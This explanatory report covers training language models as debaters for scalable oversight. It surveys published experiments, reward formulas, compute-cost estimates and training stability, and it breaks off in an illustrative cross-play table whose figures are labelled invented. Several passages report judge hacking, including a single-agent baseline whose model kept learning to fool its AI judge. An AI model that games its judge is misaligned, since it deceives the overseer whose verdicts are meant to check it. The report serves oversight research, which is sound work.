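# What it costs to train language models as debaters with multi-agent reinforcement learning, and whether the gains were worth it

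## How a language model is trained to debate, and who has done it

In AI safety research, debate is a method of training language models by having them argue. Two copies of a model, called the debaters, dispute a question, and a judge reads their arguments and picks a winner. Training then makes arguments like the winner's more likely and arguments like the loser's less likely. The judge can be a person, but so far it has nearly always been another language model, preferably one weaker than the debaters. Researchers hope that a judge who could not assess an answer alone can do so after an opponent has looked for its flaws. They classify debate as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot easily check, such as a long proof or a large body of code.

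### A proposal about training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, three researchers at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their game, two agents see a question and each state an answer, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point in dispute, not compare every possible destination. The method depends on the empirical claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty should be the best strategy for both agents.

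Irving and colleagues also offered an argument from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time (polynomial time) can check proposed answers to problems in NP. The same judge, watching a debate between perfect players, can decide any problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a far larger class. The researchers presented this as an analogy and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

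The argument concerns perfect play, and an ordinary language model does not play perfectly, so the 2018 paper proposes training models through self-play. In self-play, a model trains on games against copies of itself, as the superhuman Go and chess programs of the time did. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that self-play must converge to a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither copy can gain by deviating alone) in which both copies try to help the user.

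The debate can be dropped after training. Irving and colleagues note that at test time it is enough to stop once the agents have stated their answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about a recent experiment by Google DeepMind's debate team, Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise explain that at deployment they keep only the trained model's first response and discard everything else, including the opponent.

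Prompting two models to debate at inference time is a different technique, because it doesn't change their weights. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a prompted critic helps a weak judge label answers as right or wrong, without training any models. The paper also excludes a looser use of the word "debate", in which several models discuss a question in rounds and take a majority vote, with no judge.

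The 2018 paper did not train any debaters either. Its one machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a digit from six of its pixels, then used it as the judge without further training. Two players who could see the whole image claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when shown randomly chosen pixels and 88.9 percent of the time after a debate. But the players chose their pixels by tree search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge. The result is evidence of how much near-perfect play can help a judge, but the experiment did not test whether training would produce such play.

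### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something scores it, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward. A debater's output is a speech, and its reward comes from the judge's verdict. This is called multi-agent reinforcement learning because two players learn at once and each player's reward depends on what the other has learned.

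The earliest published attempt to train language models to debate for the sake of oversight is *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), which includes pseudo-code short enough to follow line by line. Its questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Radhakrishnan cut the four options to two and let only the debaters read the passage. The judge sees the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters write or quote. A small program checks each quotation against the passage and marks it as verified or unverified. This hidden-passage version of QuALITY became the standard testbed for early work. It simulates a weak supervisor by giving the debaters more knowledge than the judge, though not necessarily more skill.

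One step of training then runs as follows.

1. The program draws a question and gives the same model two prompts, one asking it to defend answer A and the other asking it to defend answer B.
2. The model writes one argument under each prompt. Neither copy sees the other's argument, so each has to anticipate its opponent.
3. The judge reads the question, both answers and both arguments. The program does not wait for a written verdict. It reads off the judge's logits for the tokens "A" and "B", that is, the raw scores from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next token.
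4. The argument for A receives the logit of A minus the logit of B as its reward. The argument for B receives the same number with the sign reversed.
5. Both arguments, with their prompts and rewards, feed an update of the single set of weights. The update rule is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model.

In symbols, if ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the two logits, then

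r_A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B and r_B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A = −r_A.

A difference of logits is a logarithm of odds. A judge who finds A nine times as likely as B hands out about +2.2 and −2.2; a judge who is evenly split hands out zero to both, and the debate contributes no push in either direction. One complete sampled debate of this kind is a rollout, and here each rollout yields two training examples. (Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a preference model, a network that predicts which responses people like, and later found it unnecessary.)

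These formulas don't include the correct answer, so in principle the loop could run on questions whose answers nobody knows, which is its appeal. For the same reason, the loop rewards persuading the judge by any means. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking, and it can happen in any training on a judge's verdicts.

When both debaters share one set of weights, they improve at the same rate. Irving and colleagues counted this among the advantages of debate, because the model starts against a weak opponent and faces stronger ones as its skill grows.

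In another version, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. The plan that Anthropic shared with researchers at New York University called for a judge trained extensively in this way, on questions where the experimenters know the truth. Training the judge is a separate intervention, and it needs correct-answer labels, which debater training does not. Irving and colleagues avoided training the players and judge together in their digit experiment because doing so assumes knowledge of the truth during the game, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. If debaters and judge both learn and the judge becomes more accurate, the increase alone does not show whose learning produced it.

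### Assigned answers, or a proposer and a critic

In the QuALITY experiments, the debate is symmetric. One copy of the model defends the correct answer and the other defends a plausible wrong one. The dataset determines which side each copy defends. The copies therefore always disagree, and success is easy to measure as judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer.

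The 2018 proposal, in a section titled "No one is forced to lie", lets the agents choose what to argue for and even agree, partly to avoid training them explicitly for deception. This format instead assigns the answers, so half of all speeches defend a false one, and training rewards the model when those speeches persuade the judge. Because both answers come from the dataset, the model also doesn't learn to give better answers itself, only to write arguments that leave the judge better or worse informed.

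The newer experiments mostly use a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes a solution to an open problem, the critic attacks it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. (Some papers call the proposer a generator, or name the pair Alice and Bob.) Judge accuracy is the share of solutions that the judge correctly accepts or rejects. Proposer accuracy is the share of the trained proposer's solutions that are correct, regardless of the judge's decision. Judge accuracy can fall while proposer accuracy rises, so a gain in one doesn't imply a gain in the other. Proposer accuracy is the measure that matters to anyone who plans to deploy the proposer without the critic.

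Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind DeepMind's blog post, give the clearest account of the reward in this format. They sample eight independent verdicts from the judge on each debate. If r is the fraction that favours the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r, so six verdicts for the proposer give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither debater is assigned a false answer to defend, but the critic gains when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. One of the prompts casts the critic as an "Honest Broker" who should confirm correct work, yet the critic's reward falls if doing so persuades the judge. Elasky and colleagues avoid this conflict in their prompted debates by letting the critic agree or disagree with the solution and allowing both sides to win.

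When a debate has several turns, it is unclear which speech deserves credit for the verdict. Kenton and colleagues handle this by picking one turn at random in each training debate. The model writes the earlier turns once, and these stay fixed. At the chosen turn it writes several alternative speeches, and the debate continues from each one to its own verdict. Only these alternative speeches are used to update the model. In a two-turn debate, roughly half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic, and both update the same weights.

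### The single-agent yardsticks

To find out whether training against an opponent helps, researchers also have to train a model without one. In work where models are assigned answers to defend, this comparison is called consultancy. A single model argues to the judge and nobody replies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and strengthen the comparison in two ways. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates two separate consultancies, one for each answer, and the experimenters average the ratings. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sides together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case. Both are ways of evaluating the consultant and involve no further training.

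By that definition, the judge in Radhakrishnan's debates reads something very like a double consultancy, because his debaters never see each other's arguments either. His setup is a debate because of the training, in which each argument's reward depends on a direct comparison with a rival argument for the other answer.

For open problems, the natural baseline is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model trains on the scores that an AI judge gives to its outputs. A proposer–critic debate without the critic is RLAIF, and there is no sharp line between RLAIF and consultancy. Elasky and colleagues order the protocols by how much the judge sees. The protocol closest to ordinary RLAIF shows the judge only the problem and the answer. Consultancy adds a one-sided defence of the answer, and debate adds the critic.

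Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, provides an approximate ceiling. The proposer trains alone, and instead of a judge, a program checks its final answer against a known correct one. Kenton and colleagues use mathematics problems because they have known answers. In their debate and RLAIF runs, they use those answers only to measure results. People want debate for tasks that would have no answer key, since developers could train directly on the answers if they had them.

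Two further comparisons help isolate what the opponent contributes. The first trains the proposer against a fixed critic, which is prompted but not trained, to test whether the opponent has to improve at all. The second, best-of-N, samples N outputs and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, without changing the model's weights. Radhakrishnan used it to check, before running reinforcement learning, that selecting arguments for persuasiveness made a debater win more often. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, extends best-of-N to both sides of a debate. The group samples many critiques of each solution, gives more weight to those that most lower the judge's confidence, and then selects the solutions that hold up best against them. This imitates a contest between a stronger proposer and a stronger critic on each question, but,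 as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges, it cannot show what a model would learn on one question and carry over to the next.

### Who has trained debaters

Arnesen and colleagues at New York University worked with Llama3-8B, a small open model. In an earlier write-up, the NYU Alignment Research Group said it hoped the project would support oversight research outside the major laboratories by using open models and code. Arnesen and colleagues kept the hidden-passage setup and gave each debater two speeches, so that the second could respond to the opponent's first. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier debate studies. Without that tuning, it sided with a lone consultant 72 percent of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

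They chose direct preference optimization (DPO) over PPO because it is easier to implement and tune. DPO trains on pairs of outputs written for the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It adjusts the weights to make the preferred output more probable relative to the other, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The model generates no text while its weights are being updated. The pairs came from self-play. At each of its turns, the debater under study wrote two speeches, and the debate split into two branches, one for each speech. Two turns produced four endings, all of which the judge scored, and three pairs of speeches to compare. Two such debates on each of 1,252 questions gave 7,512 pairs per round.

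Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also had the judge's confidence, so they made the target depend on the margin:

P(speech 0 beats speech 1) = σ(γ·r₀ − γ·r₁)

Here r₀ and r₁ are the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side after each speech. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and γ is a constant that they set to 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 80 percent confident and the other 60 percent, the target is a preference of about 80 percent for the first. At 95 and 5 percent, the target is nearly 100 percent. They also tried the logit of the judge's confidence as the reward, which is close to Radhakrishnan's choice. The resulting debater won 42 percent of its debates against one trained on the plain confidence.

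The NYU researchers did this twice. After the first round they sampled new debates from the improved model, pooled the new pairs with the old, and trained again from the original starting point. This is self-play, but not online multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each player's opponent changes with every update. The model that generated the NYU debates changed only once, so the experiment largely avoided any difficulties that come from two players continuously adapting to each other.

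In 2026, Wells and colleagues and a DeepMind team, Kenton and colleagues, each published an experiment that used online training for a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues describe the two experiments as concurrent. Wells and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Their policy (the model under training) started slightly below its judge on the task and soon overtook it.

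In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried a more elaborate game, prover–estimator debate, which theorists designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a sub-argument too hard to check. A prover splits a claim into subclaims, an estimator estimates the probability of each, and the prover picks which subclaim to pursue next, ideally one where the estimator is badly wrong. When the splitting ends, a stronger language model, the oracle, checks the remaining claim. Guan and Hou gave each role its own copy of the weights. Only the prover learned by reinforcement, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each sampled output relative to others from the same prompt. The estimator learned by supervised training to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's verdicts.

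| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Task | Game | Training of the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan, Anthropic, 2023 | Claude 2, shared weights | Claude 2; fixed in some runs, trained in others | QuALITY, passage hidden from the judge | Assigned answers, one speech each | PPO, online self-play |
| Arnesen and colleagues, NYU, 2024 | Llama3-8B, shared weights | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | QuALITY (hard subset), passage hidden from the judge | Assigned answers, two speeches each | Two rounds of modified DPO on self-play data |
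| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | Proposer and critic | Online reinforcement learning, self-play |
| Kenton and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, shared weights | Frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | AIME-like mathematics | Proposer and critic, with a rebuttal in some runs | Proprietary online algorithm, self-play |
| Guan and Hou, Harvard, 2026 | Llama-3.2-1B (3B and 8B in further runs), separate weights | GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 as oracle | QuALITY, passage visible | Prover and estimator | GRPO for the prover, supervised learning for the estimator |

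The judges in this table are weak in different senses. Only Wells and colleagues and the DeepMind team used a judge from a smaller or less capable model than the debaters. Anthropic's judge came from the same model family as the debaters and was weaker only in that it couldn't see the passage. GPT-4-Turbo was a far stronger model than the 8B debaters it judged, and Guan and Hou's oracle was much stronger than their prover. A good result with a hidden passage may therefore be partly due to the debaters supplying evidence from it, which is different from helping a judge follow reasoning beyond its ability.

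Five experiments in about three years is a small literature. Arnesen and colleagues named only one predecessor, Radhakrishnan. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cited only two earlier cases of training by debate, the NYU experiment and that of Wells and colleagues. Self-play itself is common, but *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers use it mainly to generate synthetic data for weaker models, and rarely as a live method of alignment. Other projects train language models against each other with rewards from the rules of a game or from reference answers, so they don't rely on a fallible judge. The five experiments that did rely on one differ widely in cost and findings, and no two used the same debaters, judge and task.

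## Compute: what a debate run uses beside a single-agent run

Only Wells and colleagues have published an estimate of what it costs to train a debater, about $250 for one run. They did not say what the same run would cost without an opponent, which we need to know to judge whether debate is expensive, but their assumptions are detailed enough to calculate it.

The cost of any such run has the same parts:

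cost = steps × rollouts per step × (T_read × p_read + T_gen × p_gen + T_train × p_train) + judge calls

Each T is the number of tokens of one kind in a rollout, and each p is the price of one token of that kind. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

A step is one update of the model's weights. The number of rollouts in a step is the number of questions in the batch times the number of debates on each question. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates per question because their algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role on the same question. With only one debate per question, each reward would equal that average and the model would learn nothing.

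The three kinds of token have different prices because they involve different amounts of work. A model reads all the tokens in a prompt at once, but needs a separate pass through the network to write each new token. In training, it runs forward over the text and then backward to work out how each weight should change. Thinking Machines, whose training service Wells and colleagues rented, lists separate prices for these in *Models & Pricing*. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model of about the same size as theirs, it charges $0.45 per million tokens read, $1.335 per million generated and $1.177 per million trained on.

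Reading takes little compute per token, but a debate requires a lot of it, since each speaker has to read what came before. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) isolates this effect. It prompted small models, without training them, to discuss problems in rounds, and compared this with one model answering each problem nine times independently. The two methods generated roughly equal numbers of tokens, but the discussions used 2.3 to 4.1 times as many tokens in total because the models re-read a growing transcript in every round. The discussions also took about 1.6 times as long.

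How much compute a judge call uses depends on the judge's design. Anthropic's judge supplied only logits, so it needed a single pass over the arguments. The judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues wrote out eight verdicts per solution. In the single-agent baseline, these were initially about 3,000 words each, or about 24,000 words in total, although the model writing them was smaller and used less compute per word.

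Two projects outside debate measured how much compute a language-model judge adds to reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a run with a judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, while standard training took 8.8 hours on four. The run with a judge therefore used about two-thirds more GPU-hours (58.5 against 35.2; a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a run with a 32-billion-parameter judge used 240 GPU-hours, and a run scored by eight tiny models used 48, plus a one-time 24 hours to train the tiny judge. So the choice of judge can affect total compute more than the presence of an opponent does. But a single-agent run trained on an AI judge's scores also needs a judge, so the only judging compute that debate adds is for the additional verdicts and the additional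 text per verdict.

### A $250 run, item by item

Wells and colleagues estimated the compute for the longer of their two debate formats. Each debate has six generations: the proposer reasons privately and writes a solution, the critic reasons privately and writes a critique, the proposer replies, and the critic replies last. The estimate assumes that every generation reaches the 768-token cap. Each step has 64 questions with eight debates per question, for a total of 512 debates.

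- **Read.** The average prompt contains about two earlier generations and 200 tokens of instructions, or roughly 1,750 tokens. Six prompts make about 10,000 tokens per debate and 5 million per step. At $0.12 per million, that costs $0.60.
- **Generated.** Six generations of 768 tokens make about 4,500 per debate and 2 million per step. At $0.30 per million, that also costs $0.60.
- **Trained on.** The proposer's side of the debate, including the opponent's text that it had to read, comes to about 3,500 tokens, and the critic's side to about 4,200. Together they make about 4 million per step. At $0.36 per million, that costs $1.44.

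The sum is $2.64 per step, which Wells and colleagues give as around $2.50, so a run of 100 steps costs about $250. A modest comparison of four configurations, each repeated three times, takes twelve runs and costs about $3,000. They warn that it is easy to spend that much overnight. Their first estimates were too low by about a factor of ten because they had forgotten to count the eight debates per question.

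This forecast leaves out the cost of the judge. If the judge reads the four public speeches and a short prompt, it reads about 3,300 tokens per debate, or 1.7 million per step. Thinking Machines charges $0.195 per million input tokens for Qwen3-8B, which is about the size of the Llama judge. At that price, the judge would add about 33 cents per step, not counting the tokens it writes.

Nobody can buy the same run today, because Thinking Machines retired both the debater and judge models in June 2026. With the same token counts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would cost about $10 per step, or $1,000 for 100 steps. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the most expensive priced model on the list, would cost about $215 per step, or $21,500 for 100 steps. Even that is probably too low, because Kimi-K3.1-Pro always reasons before it answers and would rarely fit its reasoning into 768 tokens. Wells and colleagues expected a larger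 or newer model to raise the cost by about a factor of ten, but on this list it can raise the cost by nearly a factor of a hundred.

### The same run without a critic

Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer alone, once on a judge's scores and once on known answers, but they did not estimate what those runs cost. The figures below are this report's own estimates, which apply the same assumptions and prices to a proposer that only reasons and writes a solution, and to the shorter debate format, which stops after the first critique.

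The proposer alone reads 200 tokens of instructions before reasoning, and 200 + 768 before writing its solution, which makes 1,168. It generates 2 × 768 = 1,536 tokens. Training covers both generations and the instructions, 1,736 tokens in all. With 512 rollouts per step, the cost is

512 × (1,168 × $0.12 + 1,536 × $0.30 + 1,736 × $0.36) / 1,000,000 ≈ $0.63.

| Per rollout | Proposer alone | Solution and critique | Full four-turn debate |
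|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Tokens read | 1,170 | 3,870 | 9,650 |
| Tokens generated | 1,540 | 3,070 | 4,610 |
| Tokens trained on | 1,740 | 4,240 | 7,700 |
| Cost of a step (512 rollouts) | $0.63 | $1.49 | $2.72 |
| Cost of 100 steps | $63 | $149 | $272 |

(The last column comes to $272 and not $250 because it rounds less along the way.)

Training the proposer in the full debate takes a little over four times as much compute as training it alone, and training it with one critique takes more than twice as much. None of the three columns includes the judge.

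The cost ratio doesn't depend much on the price list. The full debate generates three times as many tokens as the proposer alone, trains on 4.4 times as many and reads eight times as many, so any set of prices would give a ratio between three and eight. At current prices for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, it is a little over four. Discounts for repeated text don't change it much either. On most models, Thinking Machines charges a fifth of the usual reading price for prompt text its servers have recently processed. If that discount applied to every token read, the debate would cost $2.25 per step and the proposer alone $0.57, a ratio of about four to one.

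In dollars, though, the gap is about $200 per run, which is small next to almost any other expense in a research project. It would matter in a commercial training run, where the same ratio would apply to a much larger base cost.

### Counting speeches in the NYU experiment

Arnesen and colleagues published no prices, but they described their sampling in enough detail to count the speeches and verdicts. In each branching debate, the target (the debater under study) writes two speeches per turn and its opponent writes one. The first turn has three speeches and each of the two branches has three more, so producing three preference pairs takes nine speeches and four verdicts.

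One round of data collection has 2,504 such debates, two per question. The NYU researchers' description of the training suggests that they sampled consultancy in the same way. If so, the consultant writes two speeches, then two more after each of those, for six in all, and the judge again scores four transcripts.

| Per round of data collection | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches for three preference pairs | 9 | 6 |
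| Speeches in total | 22,536 | 15,024 |
| Transcripts judged | 10,016 | 10,016 |
| Preference pairs | 7,512 | 7,512 |
| Story tokens read, if nothing is reused | 225 million | 150 million |

The last row accounts for most of the compute. Each speech requires the whole story in the prompt, and the stories run to more than 10,000 tokens, while a speech is a few paragraphs. Reusing an already processed story could greatly reduce the reading, at best to one pass per side per question, or about 25 million tokens. But reuse normally requires prompts that are identical from the first word through the end of the story. The NYU prompts put the debater's name and instructions before the story, and the researchers varied the wording during training, so reuse may have saved much less.

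Training also processes the stories, because DPO runs the model over both speeches in a pair, each with its full prompt. The first round of training used 7,512 pairs and the second used the pooled 15,024. A single pass over each dataset therefore covers 45,072 speeches and at least 450 million tokens. The model also read 450 million tokens during the two rounds of sampling.

At the current Thinking Machines prices for Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size as the NYU debater, the debate run would cost about $88 for reading and $198 for training, or roughly $290 in total. The consultancy run would cost about $59 for reading and the same $198 for training, or roughly $260, so debate would cost about 11 percent more. These totals exclude the generated text, the reference model used in DPO and the judge. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, read 20,032 transcripts over the two rounds, at an unknown cost. Each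 debate transcript had four speeches, twice as many as a consultancy transcript. Arnesen and colleagues thank OpenAI for API credits and NYU's computing centre for in-kind support.

### Why one game costs four times as much and another barely more

Part of the difference between 11 percent and a factor of four comes from the task. When every prompt starts with a long story, a few more speeches add little to the total compute. The larger part comes from the debate's format, particularly which speeches the developer wants the model to learn from.

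In a symmetric debate, both sides do the same job. Anthropic's version is the clearest case, because one judge call yields two training examples where a consultancy would yield one. Per example, the debate needs no more writing than the consultancy and half as many judge calls, although the judge reads twice as much in each call. The debaters never see each other's text, so they use no compute reading it, and having an opponent adds almost no extra compute per example.

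The NYU sampling is somewhat less efficient. Only the target's six speeches form pairs for training, and the opponent's three serve only as context, so the ratio of speeches generated to speeches used in training is nine to six. The number of pairs is the same with or without an opponent, so training compute doesn't change.

A proposer–critic debate is different if the developer plans to deploy only the proposer, because some of the generations then serve only to improve the reward signal in training. In the format Wells and colleagues analyzed, a deployed model would produce only the first two of the six generations. The critic's three account for half of the generated tokens, and its side of the debate for about 55 percent of the tokens trained on. The remaining generation, the proposer's reply to the critic, also has no use after training. The critic's share would not be overhead if the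 developer also had a use for the critic, such as reviewing other models' work.

In some games, a critic can also reduce the amount of checking needed. *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator and a critic together on free-form text and code, and found that the critic reduced the number of verifications while the results beat those of exhaustive verification. This saving is possible when checking everything about an output uses most of the resources. In the experiments of Wells and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues, the judge gives an overall verdict on the solution with or without a critic, so the critique only adds to what the judge must read.

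### What DeepMind reported

Kenton and colleagues give no prices or token counts, but they list ways debate training was less efficient than the single-agent baseline. Only half of each batch trains the proposer's solutions, and the debate run needs more steps to reach its peak accuracy. They also had to choose between sharing one set of weights, which lets the two roles interfere with each other's learning, and giving each role its own, which would double the memory needed.

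The batch is halved because Kenton and colleagues branch each debate at one randomly chosen turn, where the model writes k alternative speeches. They do not disclose k. If the chosen turn is the solution, the model writes k solutions and one critique of each; if it is the critique, the model writes one solution and k critiques of it. Both cases produce k debates, and the judge gives eight verdicts on each.

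Two questions, one of each kind, yield k solutions that train the proposer. To produce them, the model writes k + 1 solutions and 2k critiques, and the judge gives 16k verdicts. The single-agent baseline gets k training solutions from k written solutions and 8k verdicts. So each solution that trains the proposer takes about three written responses instead of one, and 16 verdicts instead of 8. In the version with a rebuttal, where the random choice falls on the solution only a third of the time, the same count gives about six responses and 24 verdicts.

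Critiques take more compute than their length suggests, because the limits of 50 to 150 words apply only to what the judge sees. The critic first reasons at length in private, and that reasoning doesn't count toward the limit. The published material doesn't show whether checking a hard solution takes as much reasoning as producing one or much less. The critic's half of the batch also updates the same weights, so learning to find mistakes might help the model avoid them. The accounting above doesn't include that possible benefit.

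DeepMind's statement about memory applies to training all of a model's weights, as its researchers did. To save memory, Arnesen and colleagues instead trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. The service that Wells and colleagues rented also trains adapters. With this method, two roles could share the frozen model and have one adapter each, so the second role would need only a small fraction of the memory of a second model. Separate weights therefore add a lot of memory for a laboratory doing full training, but little for an academic group using adapters.

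A debate run whose debaters share weights need not use more memory than a single-agent run. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) measured memory use and training time in a related game, in which one model learns both to write harmful prompts and to resist them. Training both roles used no more GPU memory than training the defender alone. It took 44 to 48 percent longer, close to the 50 percent increase in training examples.

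### What nobody has published

No GPU-hours are available for the debate runs of Anthropic, Arnesen and colleagues, Wells and colleagues or Kenton and colleagues. Anthropic reports checkpoints up to step 50 and a training set of 1,586 questions, but no batch size, hardware or other measure of compute. Arnesen and colleagues released their code and most of their settings. The closest thing to a hardware description is in the NYU group's earlier write-up, which mentions compressing its models to four bits per weight to fit on one A100, a data-centre GPU. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, don't disclose their batch size, and report training progress only as a percentage of the full run. Their debate run stopped improving about 40 percent of the way through, but they don't say how many steps that took.

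Secrecy explains some of this, but the figures aren't hard to produce. *GameSmith* (2026), on self-play in automatically generated games, gives a full account of its compute based on the timings in its logs. Its twelve self-play runs of 200 steps took about 9,100 GPU-hours, or about 760 each, and the whole study took about 14,000, including evaluation and side experiments.

Multiplying the known factors can't make up for the lack of measured totals. For DeepMind's debate, this would give a factor of 24, from three responses per useful solution, a doubling because only half the batch trains solutions, and a quadrupling because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability. But the three responses already include the effect of the halved batch. The halved batch and the lower learning rate are also the reasons Kenton and colleagues give for the slower rise to peak accuracy, so an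 estimate that used the number of additional steps would have to leave both factors out. And a learning rate four times lower doesn't imply four times as many steps, because the number of steps to a peak also depends on how noisy the updates are and on when the model starts to exploit the judge.

GPU-hours don't rise in proportion to tokens either. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), a small vision-language model learned through self-play by writing its own flawed examples, repairing them and checking the results. It generated 1,126 tokens per item, about 24 times the 46 generated by a pipeline with a fixed set of flawed examples. But the self-play run used 88 GPU-hours, less than twice the fixed pipeline's 48. Generation took only 4.8 of those 48 hours, so the increase started from a small base.

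Generation takes up a much larger share of training for reasoning models. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured it at 65 to 72 percent of the time of each step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier figures of roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, with long outputs, over 90 percent, and adds its own of 49 and 58 percent. Wells and colleagues estimate that generation makes up only about a quarter of the price and training more than half, but their outputs were short, and rental prices per token don't measure time. On a group's own machines, with a model that reasons for thousands of tokens, most of the overhead would probably depend on the length of the critic's private reasoning. The turns also have to run in sequence, because the critic needs a solution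 to critique. Running many debates at once keeps the processors busy, but each step still lasts at least as long as its slowest debate.

With the compute needed for 100 steps of full debate, Wells and colleagues could have trained the proposer alone for more than 400 steps, but this matters only if the developer has a use for the extra steps. In DeepMind's single-agent baseline, the solutions peaked in quality and then got worse as training continued, because the model went on learning to fool the judge. A developer in that position would do better to stop early and save the money, but without an answer key, they have no direct way to tell when the peak has passed.

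## Stability: what goes wrong when both players learn at once

The cost of training debaters includes failed runs and whatever it takes to prevent them. Kenton and colleagues report that debate made reinforcement learning harder in general, and their early debate runs went wrong until they limited how much the critic could write.

A two-player run is stable if tests against more than their current opponent show that both players keep improving, or at least keep what they have learned. A run can become unstable in four ways.

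The most basic problem is that each player's reward depends on its opponent, so it shifts whenever the opponent changes. Suppose a solution wins six of the judge's eight votes and earns 0.75. A few updates later, the critic has learned to spot a gap in such solutions, and the same text earns 0.5. The proposer has not become worse, but if the training algorithm still uses 0.75 as the expected reward, it will penalize the solution. Every two-player run has this problem to some degree, but it becomes serious when one player changes faster than the other can adapt.

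One player can also dominate. The loser then has little to learn from, because all its attempts at a question often earn the same reward. If the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, each question gets eight debates, and the critic wins 95 percent of the time, the proposer loses all eight debates on about two-thirds of the questions. On those questions, its rewards don't show which of its solutions was best.

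Cycling is when the players keep changing strategies without getting better, as in rock-paper-scissors. A critic might learn to attack skipped steps, which teaches the proposer to write longer solutions. The critic might then learn to attack their length, which teaches the proposer to skip steps again. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes cycling as a known limitation of self-play, in which agents can forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves.

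Finally, play can collapse. The model stops reasoning before it answers, or writes much the same speech whatever the question.

### Testing for progress with cross-play

Average reward, the usual measure of progress in a reinforcement-learning run, is nearly useless in debate. The proposer receives r and the critic 1 − r, so the average over both roles is always one half. Plotting each role's reward separately would show whether one role dominates, but both rewards can stay flat whether the players are improving at the same rate, cycling through the same strategies, or producing empty speeches.

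In a related experiment, a flat win rate in self-play was consistent with either steady progress or none. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. At three points in training, they matched the model against its own version from 16 steps earlier. It won 52.3 percent of games at step 16, 51.7 percent at step 128 and 50.9 percent at step 384. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an opponent that stays challenging. If the model beat its earlier version 51.5 percent of the time every 16 steps and each gain carried over, the final version would beat the untrained model about 81 percent of the time. If later gains undid earlier ones, it might win only half. Their 4-billion-parameter model's scores outside the games are better evidence of progress, as its average on eight reasoning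 benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5 percent.

Cross-play is a more direct test. Researchers save versions of both players during training and match proposers from one point against critics from another. If later proposers beat the same early critic more often, they have learned something that works against it. The invented figures below show the proposer's win rate in three runs that look identical in self-play.

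| Match | Both improving | Going in circles | Neither learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic from the same step | 50% | 50% | 50% |
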